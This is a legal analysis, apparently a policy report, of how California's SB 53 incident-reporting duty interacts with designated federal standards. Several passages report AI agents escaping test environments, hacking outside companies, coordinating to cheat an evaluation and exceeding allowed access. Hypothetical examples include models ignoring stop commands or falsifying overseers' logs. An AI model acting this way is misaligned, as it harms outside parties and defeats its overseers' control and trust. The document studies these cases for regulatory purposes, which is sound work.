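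A court could correct a serious misreading. In the Family Code case, the Court of Appeal decided what "substantially equivalent" meant without deferring to the trial judge. It would presumably do the same for SB 53's wording, but judges tend to give agencies more latitude on how a standard applies to particular facts, especially technical ones. A designation of the 20-day rule would be much harder to overturn than one of the 72-hour rule.

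OES can also use its discretion to be strict. Under subdivision (h), the agency "may" designate a document, so it could turn down a federal standard that was better than California's, or wait to see whether companies actually followed it. The objection is therefore strongest if OES is short of staff or under pressure to reduce paperwork for developers, and weaker if it compares each element carefully and publishes its reasons.

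OES can only compare a federal document with what California itself requires. SB 53 does not require reports of most near misses, or of a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. OES could therefore review a federal rule with the same gaps carefully and still find it equivalent.

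## How much the state itself requires, and the proposals to require more

California itself requires little incident reporting, mostly because lawmakers tied the requirement to actual harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company, and the law did not require a report. In November, the state published a plan to expand the reporting requirement.

### What the September 2025 amendments left out

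Of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, only deception of the developer counts even if nobody has been harmed. Lawmakers added some of the harm requirements in the September 2025 rewrite. The California State Assembly's privacy committee wrote that some categories now cover only incidents that "actually result in harm". It did not name them, but the description best fits theft of weights and loss of control, because both would still make sense without an injury requirement. Another change in 2025 strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths, the figure in the Assembly's July analysis, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the enacted law. The lower threshold does not require companies to report near misses, because the catastrophe still has to happen first.

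Some invented examples show how much falls outside the duty:

- Spies copy the complete weights of a frontier model and take them abroad. Nobody gets hurt, so the developer need not tell the state, even though the spies could now remove the model's safeguards.
- A model running equipment in a chemical plant ignores commands to stop, and an engineer cuts the power a few seconds before a tank bursts.
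- An agent escapes its developer's control and wipes the records of a pharmacy chain, which costs the chain $400 million. The damage is real, but there are no injuries and the loss is below $1 billion.

A harm test does give companies a fairly clear rule for what to report, and it spares OES from sorting through hundreds of minor events. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

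The test suits some incidents much better than others, though. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature wrote that incident reporting enables "monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence", and injuries are a natural thing to count for a product already in public use. But SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, where a serious failure may hurt nobody at first.

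### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while evaluating internal research models, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's own systems and hacked into Hugging Face, according to Lecher in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. The state held that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin (2026) gave the same account in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico.

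The state's view is easy to defend for three of the four incident categories. The model weights category requires a death or injury, and the published accounts describe none. The catastrophic risk category comes closer, because the statute's definition covers cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the definition also requires far more casualties or damage than the published accounts describe.

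The intrusion fits the term "loss of control" almost exactly, and the injury requirement is the only reason it doesn't qualify. If the September 2025 amendments added that requirement, as the committee's wording suggests, they removed the company's clearest duty to report.

Deception is the hardest category to rule out, and it involves three separate questions:

- Did the agents use "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI? Breaking through a security barrier does not necessarily deceive anyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, wrote that the models had reportedly been looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation, and that they had worked together through message boards without humans. Cheating on a test is closer to deception, especially if the agents also tried to hide what they were doing.
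- Did the exception for tests designed to elicit deception apply? OpenAI was testing the models, but a test of some other ability would not qualify merely because the models cheated on it.
- Did the conduct demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk"? An unsupervised attack on an outside company is decent evidence that it did. A skeptic could answer that the harm fell far short of a catastrophe and that the attack did not make one much more likely.

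A cautious company might have filed a report on this basis, but a company that declined would have had a reasonable legal argument. The developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported, so an unclear category produces fewer reports than its wording might suggest.

The intrusion was not an isolated event. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* noted that Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organizations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and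 said that the model had never compromised its systems. Anthropic told the government about the incident, although SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report.

Wiener blamed Newsom for the gap. According to Pho, he said the Governor should have gone with the original draft instead of vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. SB 1047's outside audits might have uncovered weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July. Wiener's point is weaker as a criticism of the reporting rule, because the injury requirements were in SB 53 when the Legislature passed it, and he was the author of that bill too. Lawmakers could have required a report of the Hugging Face attack by leaving those requirements out, without reviving SB 1047.

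### The Attorney General's suit

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue to enforce SB 53's reporting duty, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under older, more general law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives two grounds: that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects the public at large, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay money.

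CBS News, CalMatters and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* mention no claim under SB 53 in their accounts of the complaint. This fits the state's position on the intrusion, because a company cannot be penalized for failing to report something it had no duty to report. Without such a claim, the case is unlikely to settle what SB 53's incident categories cover.

According to NPR, the state says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", which is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Lecher reported Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had withheld details of dozens of incidents.

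No court has tested any of these allegations. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so without details it is hard to judge from the total how dangerous the incidents were. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and said OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. His reply, as reported, neither confirmed nor disputed the figure. Anthropic's disclosures support his point that the problem is common, but other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

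If the figure is roughly right, it is strong evidence that SB 53's reporting duty is too narrow for its purpose. The state would have learned of more than 80 incidents at one company through an investigation that Bonta announced in September, after the Hugging Face attack had become public. SB 53 would have required the company to report only those incidents that hurt someone or met the test for deception. The figure also supports the worry about triage, because a duty to report every loss of control could bring OES dozens of reports from a single developer, many of which might be trivial.

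### OpenAI's request to widen the law

OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, its global affairs team called the law an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and proposed two changes, according to Engadget. The changes would require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls. Constantin wrote that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

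The company defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" improves on SB 53's harm test, because an incident might qualify before anyone suffered a loss. The rest of the definition closely follows the Hugging Face attack and would do little about a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring. The proposal, as reported, was also about monitoring, and a company could monitor its models carefully without telling the state what it found.

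Monitoring still affects reporting, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and a company that does not monitor its agents may discover very little. NPR reported that OpenAI admitted after the attack to not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

In its post, OpenAI also presented state laws as a foundation for an eventual "national standard". A year earlier, Lehane had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules through federal and European commitments. The two proposals run in opposite directions, but either could serve OpenAI's interest in having one set of rules. *Trust but Verify* notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. If Congress based a national law on matching state laws, its reporting rules would probably pass California's equivalence test with little dispute.

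Some critics suspect that the request would also protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules would push costs onto independent developers and "smaller upstarts" and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in its 2025 letter, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs while early-stage teams often could not. OpenAI says that better security for training and evaluation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

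The objection that new requirements would protect large developers from smaller competitors is reasonable for mandatory monitoring, which takes staff and computing power. It is much weaker against a wider duty to report, because SB 53's report is short and the duty applies only to developers of very large models. A smaller developer's main expense would be the monitoring needed to find incidents, so the two proposals are harder to separate in practice than in principle.

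### The state's recommendations of November 2026

According to CalMatters, Newsom's September executive order asked the Government Operations Agency and OES for recommendations, including on how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agency consulted OES and four outside experts, and the state published the result on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposals, which include expanded incident reporting, independent testing of models and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

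Newsom's 85-page plan would extend companies' disclosure duties to loss-of-control cases such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The plan would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company has chosen not to report.

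The emergency deadline would apparently stay at 24 hours. Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes it as applying to imminent catastrophic risks. That may just be a loose summary, but if lawmakers adopted the wording literally, the emergency rule would become narrower, because the current one applies when even one person faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

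A 48-hour deadline would also make SB 53's failure to define discovery more important. The difference between discovering an incident on Monday and on Thursday is a fifth of the time the current rule allows, but under a 48-hour rule, a dispute over those dates could decide whether the report was late. The industry groups' complaint about incomplete facts would be stronger too, although SB 53 lets developers amend a report later.

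The proposals on federal alignment are less specific. CalMatters reported that the state would set its own standards for safety, security and transparency "while referring to national and international standards". This could mean anything from borrowing technical terms to adopting whole federal documents. Newsom presented the plan in Washington as "a template" for federal regulation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the state's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would still let states demand more, but under a ceiling California could not keep a wider duty than the federal government's. The equivalence clause assumes something like a floor, since it measures federal standards against the state's. The recommendations, as reported,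 leave open whether the clause itself should change.

None of this is law yet. Newsom signed two related bills in September, but they concern the organizations and auditors that assess AI systems, and neither changes what developers must report. According to CalMatters, legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will not be in the State Senate to write such a bill because he has won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. He has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there, so he may draft a federal standard that OES has to compare with SB 53.

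### What a federal standard has to match for now

The table compares the current duty with the two sets of proposals, using four invented incidents.

| Incident | SB 53 today | OpenAI's August 2026 proposal | The state's November 2026 recommendations, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test agents break into another company and take confidential data, with no injuries | Ordinarily no report | Developer must monitor for it | Report, probably within 48 hours |
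| An agent escapes a test environment, and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's systems | Ordinarily no report | Unclear | Probably a report |
| Spies copy a model's weights, with no injuries | No report | No change | Unclear |
| A model ignores commands to stop, and a worker suffers burns | Report within 15 days | No change | Report within 48 hours |

If a federal agency issued guidance that copied SB 53's four incident categories, deadlines and required report contents, and said its purpose was to detect catastrophic risk, OES could properly designate it. But a company following that guidance would have no clearer duty to report another Hugging Face attack to the federal government than it now has to report one to California. The equivalence clause would not have caused that gap, because the duty would be just as unclear for a company reporting directly to OES.

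The same guidance would almost certainly fail OES's comparison if the Legislature enacted the November recommendations, because it would omit most losses of control and its 15-day deadline would be more than seven times as long as the state's new one. A 72-hour federal deadline, much shorter than California's today, would become the longer of the two. OES would also have to reconsider any federal standard it had already designated. The proposals for audits and shutdown orders would not affect these decisions unless lawmakers wrote them into the reporting section, since OES compares only standards for incident reporting.

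A federal agency that wants its document to count in California therefore has an easier standard to meet now than it may have after the Legislature acts. But the federal government may already be asking for reports on a wider range of incidents than California does. Hoefer reported that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Read literally, that demand includes incidents in which no one is injured.

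## How a designation would be made and withdrawn

OES "may" designate by regulation a federal standard that meets both conditions, and it "shall" revoke the designation if the standard stops meeting them. So no one can force OES to designate a standard, though someone might be able to force it to revoke a designation.

A company that wants a designation can petition for one, because California's Government Code lets any interested person ask a state agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. The agency has 30 days to deny the petition with written reasons or schedule a public hearing. A court could probably order OES to answer a petition it had ignored, but ordinarily could not order OES to grant it.

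### The rulemaking steps

OES would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the California law on how state agencies write rules. The ordinary process has five steps:

1. OES publishes the proposed text, its reasons and a notice in a weekly state register.
2. For at least 45 days, anyone may send written comments or ask for a public hearing.
3. If OES changes the text substantially, it takes comments on the changes for at least 15 more days.
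4. OES answers the comments in writing and sends the file to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), which reviews state regulations, within a year of the notice.
5. OAL approves or rejects the regulation. Its own rules, in the California Code of Regulations' *TITLE 1. General Provisions*, allow 30 working days for this.

The comment period and OAL's review add up to about three months, even if nobody objects. OES would also need time to compare the federal document with SB 53 and to answer comments, so six months to a year seems realistic. An approved regulation then normally takes effect on the first day of a calendar quarter, unless the agency shows good cause for an earlier date.

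Contested rules can take much longer. California passed two climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261, in 2023. The Air Resources Board was still revising the rules in July 2026 and had opened a 15-day comment period on the changes, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB Posts Modified Regulations To Implement SB 261 and SB 253* (2026). A designation would be a far shorter document, but the argument over what counts as equivalent could take just as long.

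The California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) checks regulations for necessity, authority, clarity, consistency, reference and nonduplication. According to its *OAL Review for 6 APA Standards* (2023), OAL cannot approve a regulation outside the agency's express or implied authority, but it initially presumes that an agency has authority if the agency cites a suitable statute. OES would cite subdivision (h). OAL could still find that a designation conflicted with the statute, as it might with the hypothetical 72-hour rule that covers only deaths, but its job does not include replacing an agency's policy judgment with its own.

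The comment period is probably the better check on a borderline designation. Researchers, rival developers and former employees could point out incidents that the federal document does not cover, and OES would have to answer them on the record. A court reviewing the designation later would have access to those answers.

### No exemption, and a narrow emergency route

The Legislature sometimes exempts an agency from the APA so that it can act quickly. Section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces, contains no exemption, and the rest of SB 53 does not appear to contain one either. Under the Government Code, a later statute can override the APA only if it does so expressly, so the APA's ordinary process applies.

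The APA lets an agency adopt an emergency rule if it shows that it must act immediately to avoid serious harm to public peace, health, safety or general welfare, and convenience is not enough. The agency ordinarily gives interested people five working days' notice, and OAL then has 10 calendar days to approve or reject the rule. An emergency rule lasts 180 days, and the agency can renew it twice for 90 days each time while it completes the ordinary rulemaking process.

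OES would struggle to justify an emergency designation, because without one companies keep reporting to the state. An emergency revocation would be easier to defend. If a federal agency had stopped taking reports and companies on the federal route were not reporting serious incidents to anyone, OES could argue that delay in revoking the designation endangered the public. It could then end it in about three weeks.

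### When the federal text changes after designation

Federal agencies revise their documents, and SB 53 does not specify whether a designation covers later versions. If OES designated guidance with a 10-day reporting deadline and the federal agency later replaced it with a version that allows 30 days, a company on the federal route would need to know which deadline California enforces.

If a designated federal document is amended, state rules on incorporating outside documents suggest that the designation would still refer to the old version. Title 1, section 20 of the California Code of Regulations requires a regulation that incorporates a document to identify it by title and date of publication or issuance, unless a statute or other law requires the agency to adopt or enforce later amendments as well. SB 53 does not require that, since OES need not designate anything.

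A developer that declared it would use the federal route would violate California law if it ignored the designated document, so the document would have much the same force as if OES had copied it into the regulation. OES could argue that a designation only names the document and does not incorporate it, but a cautious agency would include the document's date in the designation.

If OES designated a dated version, it would need a new rulemaking for each later version. Another part of the state government already works this way. A notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's *2026 Notice Register No. 16 Z April 17 2026* (2026) proposes to adopt the 2026–27 edition of a school audit guide by revising the regulation that incorporates it. Repeating the process is manageable for an annual guide, but would be harder for AI guidance that changed every few months.

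A dated designation protects California if the federal standard is weakened without the state noticing, because the company would still have to meet the 10-day deadline. But it also partly defeats the purpose of the clause. If the federal agency changed what its reports had to contain, the company might need to prepare one report for the agency and another that satisfied the old version of the standard.

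OES might therefore prefer to designate the guidance "as amended". The constitutional objection would be that this lets a federal agency write California law. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). Residents of Alhambra proposed an ordinance requiring the city to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the City of Los Angeles and Los Angeles County paid theirs. The city council refused to put it to a vote, arguing that it would give outsiders control of Alhambra's wages.

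The court disagreed. Lawmakers had to settle the "truly fundamental issues" themselves and provide safeguards against abuse. The decision to match Los Angeles wages settled the main issue, and working out the figure each year only carried out that decision. The safeguard was that Los Angeles had no more wish to overpay its firefighters than Alhambra did. The court added that lawmakers must be able to expect any outside body to do its job reasonably.

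SB 53 fits the first part of this reasoning well, because the Legislature itself decided that a federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter. The safeguard is less convincing here, because Los Angeles would be hurt by setting its own wages too high, whereas a federal agency that relaxed its reporting rules would not be hurt by California knowing less. OES's duty to revoke would have to serve as the safeguard instead, and that works only if OES monitors the federal rules.

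Later cases suggest two further limits. In *Bagley v. City of Manhattan Beach* (1976) 18 Cal.3d 22, the California Supreme Court found *Kugler* no help where statutes showed that the Legislature wanted a particular body to make the decision. SB 53 assigns the comparison to OES, so a designation that automatically accepted every federal change would be open to the same objection. The second limit concerns private control. In *Whitmire v. City of Eureka* (1972), a California court accepted a city's argument that it could not constitutionally make private individuals' approval the only way to amend an ordinance. That case could matter if federal guidance told companies to follow reporting criteria that an industry group wrote and updated.

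An "as amended" designation would probably survive a constitutional challenge if OES reviewed each change promptly. OAL's dating rule is the more immediate obstacle.

### What triggers the duty to revoke

Under subdivision (j), OES must revoke a designation "if the requirements of subdivision (h) are no longer met". This can happen in two ways.

A designation could be revoked if the federal standard weakens. The federal agency might lengthen its deadline, drop a category of incident or withdraw the document that sets the standard. Congress could repeal a law, or a court could strike down a regulation. Revocation would probably not follow if the agency failed to read its reports or enforce its standard, because neither is part of the comparison with California's requirements.

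If OES designates the June 2027 version of some guidance and the federal agency later replaces it, the better reading is that the June 2027 version no longer "imposes or states" any current standard. A company could argue that the designated version still meets the conditions because its 10-day deadline has not changed. But under that reading, federal changes could almost never trigger subdivision (j), and the Legislature would have had little reason to write it.

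**California's duty becomes stricter.** If California amends its reporting duty, a designation can become invalid even though federal rules haven't changed. The November 2026 proposals would invalidate most designations based on today's law. The California Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions could also lead to this. If legislators lowered the computing threshold, more developers would be required to report incidents, and OES would have to decide whether a federal rule covering fewer developers was still equivalent.

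Revoking a regulation is a rulemaking, so the notice, comment and review steps apply again. SB 53 sets no deadline for OES to start or finish that process. The APA has a shortcut for changes "without regulatory effect", such as correcting a citation, but OES probably could not use it here, because a revocation changes where and how quickly companies must report.

OES could shorten the delay by writing an end point into the original designation, such as a statement that it applies only while the federal document remains in force. The designation would then end on the day the federal document was withdrawn, without a second rulemaking. A company might object that subdivision (i) lists only two ways for deemed compliance to end, withdrawal of the company's declaration and revocation by OES. But deemed compliance depends on a designated document, and none would exist after the end point.

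### Who could make OES revoke

If OES did nothing, the usual remedy would be a writ of mandate, a court order requiring a public body to perform a legal duty. The Alhambra residents in *Kugler* used one to make their city council call an election. A person seeking a writ in California ordinarily needs a direct interest in the outcome, but courts relax this requirement when the case concerns a public duty. A safety nonprofit could plausibly sue, as could a developer still reporting to California under stricter rules than its competitors.

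Private parties cannot sue a developer over a missing report, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They could probably still sue OES, because that suit would enforce the agency's duty rather than the developer's. The Attorney General is unlikely to sue OES, since that office ordinarily defends state agencies, but it could privately urge OES to act.

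The plaintiff's chances would depend on how the federal standard had changed. If a federal agency had withdrawn its guidance, a judge could see that the condition was no longer met and order OES to begin revocation. If the agency had lengthened a deadline from 10 days to 18, OES could reply that the standard was still "substantially" equivalent, and a judge would be more reluctant to overrule it. Incident reports are confidential, but federal changes of this kind are normally public, so the plaintiff would have the evidence.

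Any interested person could also ask a court to declare the designation invalid, as the Government Code allows for any regulation. Either kind of lawsuit would take months, possibly longer than revoking the designation.

### Guidance withdrawn on 1 March

Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance telling developers to report all four kinds of critical safety incident to the agency within 10 days. OES designates the guidance without setting an end point, and a large frontier developer declares that it will follow the guidance. On 1 March 2028, the agency withdraws the guidance.

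OES publishes its notice of revocation on 7 April, and comments close on 22 May. OES sends the file to OAL on 12 June, OAL approves it in late July, and OES obtains an early effective date of 1 August. This fairly quick rulemaking still leaves a five-month gap.

On 10 May, the company discovers that a model ignored commands to stop and that a worker suffered burns. The company's obligations can be read in at least three ways.

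| Reading | What the company owes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The old guidance still applies | A report to the federal agency by 20 May | The agency may no longer accept reports |
| The state duty returned on 1 March | A report to OES by 25 May | OES has not yet revoked the designation |
| Nothing applies until 1 August | No report | It defeats the purpose of the law |

The first reading relies on the word "until" in subdivision (i), under which the company is deemed in compliance until it withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. The company must therefore keep meeting the designated standards, even if no federal official wants the report. California would learn of the injury only if the federal agency passed the report on.

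The second reading relies on the words "to the extent that" in subdivision (i), which treats a developer as compliant only as far as it meets the federal standard. If that standard no longer exists, the developer has no protection and the ordinary 15-day duty applies. This reading best serves the Legislature's purpose, but developers would have to work out for themselves when the protection had ended.

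A company's lawyers might prefer the third reading. They would argue that withdrawn guidance requires nothing, so a company that does nothing has complied with it, and the designation protects the company until August. This reading is the weakest of the three, because a company can hardly comply "to the extent" of a standard that does not exist. It could still matter in practice, because a judge might be reluctant to fine a company up to $1 million for misreading an unclear statute, and the Attorney General might decide not to bring the case.

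The company can avoid the problem by withdrawing its declaration as soon as the federal agency withdraws the guidance, since SB 53 requires no notice period. It would then have to report to OES by 25 May on any reading. Filing with OES without withdrawing the declaration would be slightly riskier, because on the first reading the company would still have failed to meet the federal standard, which is a violation in itself.

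The gap is worse when California changes its own law. Suppose the designated federal guidance has a 15-day deadline, the state's 48-hour deadline takes effect on 1 January 2028, and OES revokes the designation on 1 July. The guidance is still in force, so the second reading is not available. For six months, companies reporting under the guidance could lawfully take 15 days to file reports that their competitors had to file within 48 hours.

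Legislators can prevent this fairly easily. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect the following January, which would give OES a few months to prepare the revocation. The bill could also cancel existing designations itself. An urgent bill is riskier because it takes effect immediately. A special session, which Newsom floated in September 2026 according to CalMatters, could also leave OES less time.

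### No designation by December 2026

OES does not appear to have proposed or adopted any designation by December 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which covers SB 53, mentioned no federal standard in May 2026, though this is not conclusive because the page exists mainly to collect reports. Still, OES could not adopt a designation without a public record. Even an emergency regulation goes through the California Office of Administrative Law, whose *Proposed Regulations Under Review* page lists each filing and is updated daily.

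OES has spent its first year on more basic work. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers written after the law took effect, reported that OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out interim contact details. By May, OES's cybersecurity center had a secure portal for incident reports and for large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk. The center runs the state's work on cyber threats, so its staff should be familiar with incident reports, but less so with judging whether a federal AI rule is equivalent to a state one.

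The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists a proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the whole agency in 2026–27, with most of the money for grants and disaster funding. These totals do not show how many people work on SB 53. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026), acting director Tina Curry said the budget proposed three changes to carry out recently enacted laws. She did not name SB 53 in her opening remarks, which were mostly about wildfires, federal disaster money and the state's delayed 911 system.

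OES has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at the University of Oxford. OES's handling of the 911 project is less encouraging. According to the Senate committee's agenda, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office complained that OES had not explained the costs and trade-offs of the alternatives it considered. OES could not omit that explanation from a designation, because the APA requires it to give written reasons and answer public objections.

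## What changes when a company chooses the federal route

OES has not designated a federal document, so no company can use the federal route yet. Even after OES designates one, a frontier developer must keep submitting its reports to the state until it declares to OES, under subdivision (i), that it intends to comply by following the designated document.

SB 53 does not prescribe a form or deadline for the declaration, and OES does not have to approve it, so a one-page letter naming the federal document would probably be enough. The letter might also be public, because the chaptered act, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and whistleblower reports from the Public Records Act, but not declarations. A journalist could probably find out which companies had chosen the federal route by asking OES, although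 the agency has no duty to publish a list.

After a developer declares that it will use the federal route, the state treats it as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet that standard violates SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this arrangement a "safe harbor" and does not mention that a developer can violate the law this way. A company that misses an ordinary safe harbor may still comply by meeting the general rule, but a company on the federal route that misses the federal standard breaks state law even if it meets the state's own deadline.

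### How guidance becomes enforceable

Once OES has designated a federal guidance document, a company that declares it will follow the document must do so, even though federal law does not require it to. California's Attorney General would bring any case against the company, and a California court would have to decide what the federal text meant.

The company should have to meet the standards in federal guidance even if the guidance says it creates no legal obligations, as it often does. The company's lawyers would probably cite that disclaimer, but subdivision (i) covers "meeting the standards stated by" a federal document as well as complying with its requirements. The quoted phrase would have little effect on guidance if a standard disclaimer canceled it.

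It is harder to determine how much of the designated document becomes enforceable. The violation rule refers to the document's standards, not only its reporting standards. Hoefer reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices in October 2026 on preparing for and responding to incidents. A document of that type might also advise companies to keep certain logs or rehearse a shutdown. Read literally, subdivision (i) would make it a violation of California law to skip the rehearsal.

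A court would more likely limit the rule to reporting, because the rule is in a section about incident reporting and OES would have compared only the reporting standards before designating the document. OES could avoid the dispute by designating only the chapter on reporting.

### A report on day 10

Suppose the designated guidance covers the same incidents as SB 53 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting them. Two developers each discover at noon on 1 June that a model ignored commands to stop and that a worker suffered burns. Company A has declared that it will use the federal route, and Company B has not. Both report at noon on 11 June, A to the federal agency and B to OES.

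Company B is on time because the state's deadline is 16 June. Company A's deadline was noon on 4 June, so it is a week late and has violated SB 53. The table shows how the result depends on the report date.

| Date of report | Company B, state route | Company A, federal route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | On time | On time |
| 11 June | On time | Violation |
| 21 June | Violation | Violation |

Company A should probably also file with OES by 16 June. Because it did not meet the federal standard, the state might not treat it as having complied with the section, in which case the ordinary 15-day duty would also apply. A report to OES would satisfy that duty but would not undo the missed federal deadline. If Company A filed no report with either government, the Attorney General could allege two violations, though a court might count them as one.

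Under state law, a stricter federal standard therefore binds only the companies that choose it. Company B can ignore the same guidance. If the 72-hour deadline were in a binding federal regulation, Company B would have broken federal law by waiting until 11 June, but it would still have complied with SB 53. A federal agency would have to enforce the deadline.

### Why a company might choose a stricter standard

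The federal route makes most sense for a company that must follow the federal rule anyway. SB 53 does not excuse a company from its duties under other laws, so on the state route such a company would have to file a federal report within 72 hours and a state report within 15 days. Declaring for the federal route would remove the state report, but the shorter deadline would then apply under state law too, so one late report could violate both federal and state law.

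A company might also want to keep its reports from the state. Subdivision (e) lets both OES and the Attorney General pass on incident reports, which implies that the Attorney General can obtain them, and SB 53 does not prevent the state from using a report against the company that filed it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the November suit against OpenAI, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A company that reluctant to share details might accept a tighter deadline to keep its incident reports from the state.

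A federal standard with a shorter reporting deadline than California's may be looser in other ways. "Substantially equivalent" leaves some room, so a document with a 72-hour deadline might define loss of control a little more narrowly than California does. If legislators adopted the 48-hour deadline that CalMatters reported among the November recommendations, the 72-hour deadline would also appeal to companies because it would give them more time than California's.

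Some companies would choose the federal route because they already report quickly. A developer that has built its procedures around a 72-hour deadline in another jurisdiction gives up little by accepting the same deadline in California.

These companies would find the federal route easier than the state's, or at least no harder. A developer that needed a shorter deadline to make it report promptly would have little reason to volunteer for one, so a strict but voluntary federal standard would probably not speed up many reports. A binding standard would speed up many, mostly through federal law, and SB 53 would let California also enforce it against companies that had declared they would follow it.

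### Incidents the federal standard leaves out

OES could designate a federal standard that covers the three kinds of incident involving harm but omits deception of the developer, if it judged the standard substantially equivalent anyway. If a company on the federal route then discovered that a model had been falsifying the logs its overseers read, the federal standard would not require a report, and it is unclear whether the company would have to send one to OES.

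The argument for reporting relies on the words "to the extent that". If there is no federal standard for deception, a company cannot meet one, so its deemed compliance would not cover that kind of incident and the 15-day state duty would still apply. This reading also fits the Legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally, and it would make a borderline designation much less harmful.

The company's argument is at least as good. Subdivision (i) bases compliance on how far "the frontier developer meets the standards", and this developer has met all of them, so it would be in full compliance with "this section", which includes the duty to report deception. If state law always filled the gaps, companies would have to check every incident against both sets of definitions, and the federal route would save them little work. The Legislature also gave OES the job of rejecting standards with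 serious gaps, and that job would matter less if the gaps had no effect.

The wording slightly favors the company. This differs from the earlier case of guidance that a federal agency has withdrawn, where the company has no standard left to meet. OES could settle the question by stating in the designation that it applies only to the kinds of incident the federal document covers. A careful agency would do this for any standard that did not match the state's list exactly.

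The 24-hour disclosure raises the same problem, with more at stake. It is in the same section as the 15-day report, so deemed compliance appears to cover it. OES might designate a standard that allowed 72 hours for every incident, without noticing that it lacked a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a model running equipment in a chemical plant then burned a worker and was still ignoring commands, a developer on the state route would have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the fire department, within 24 hours, while one on the federal route could argue that it had 72.

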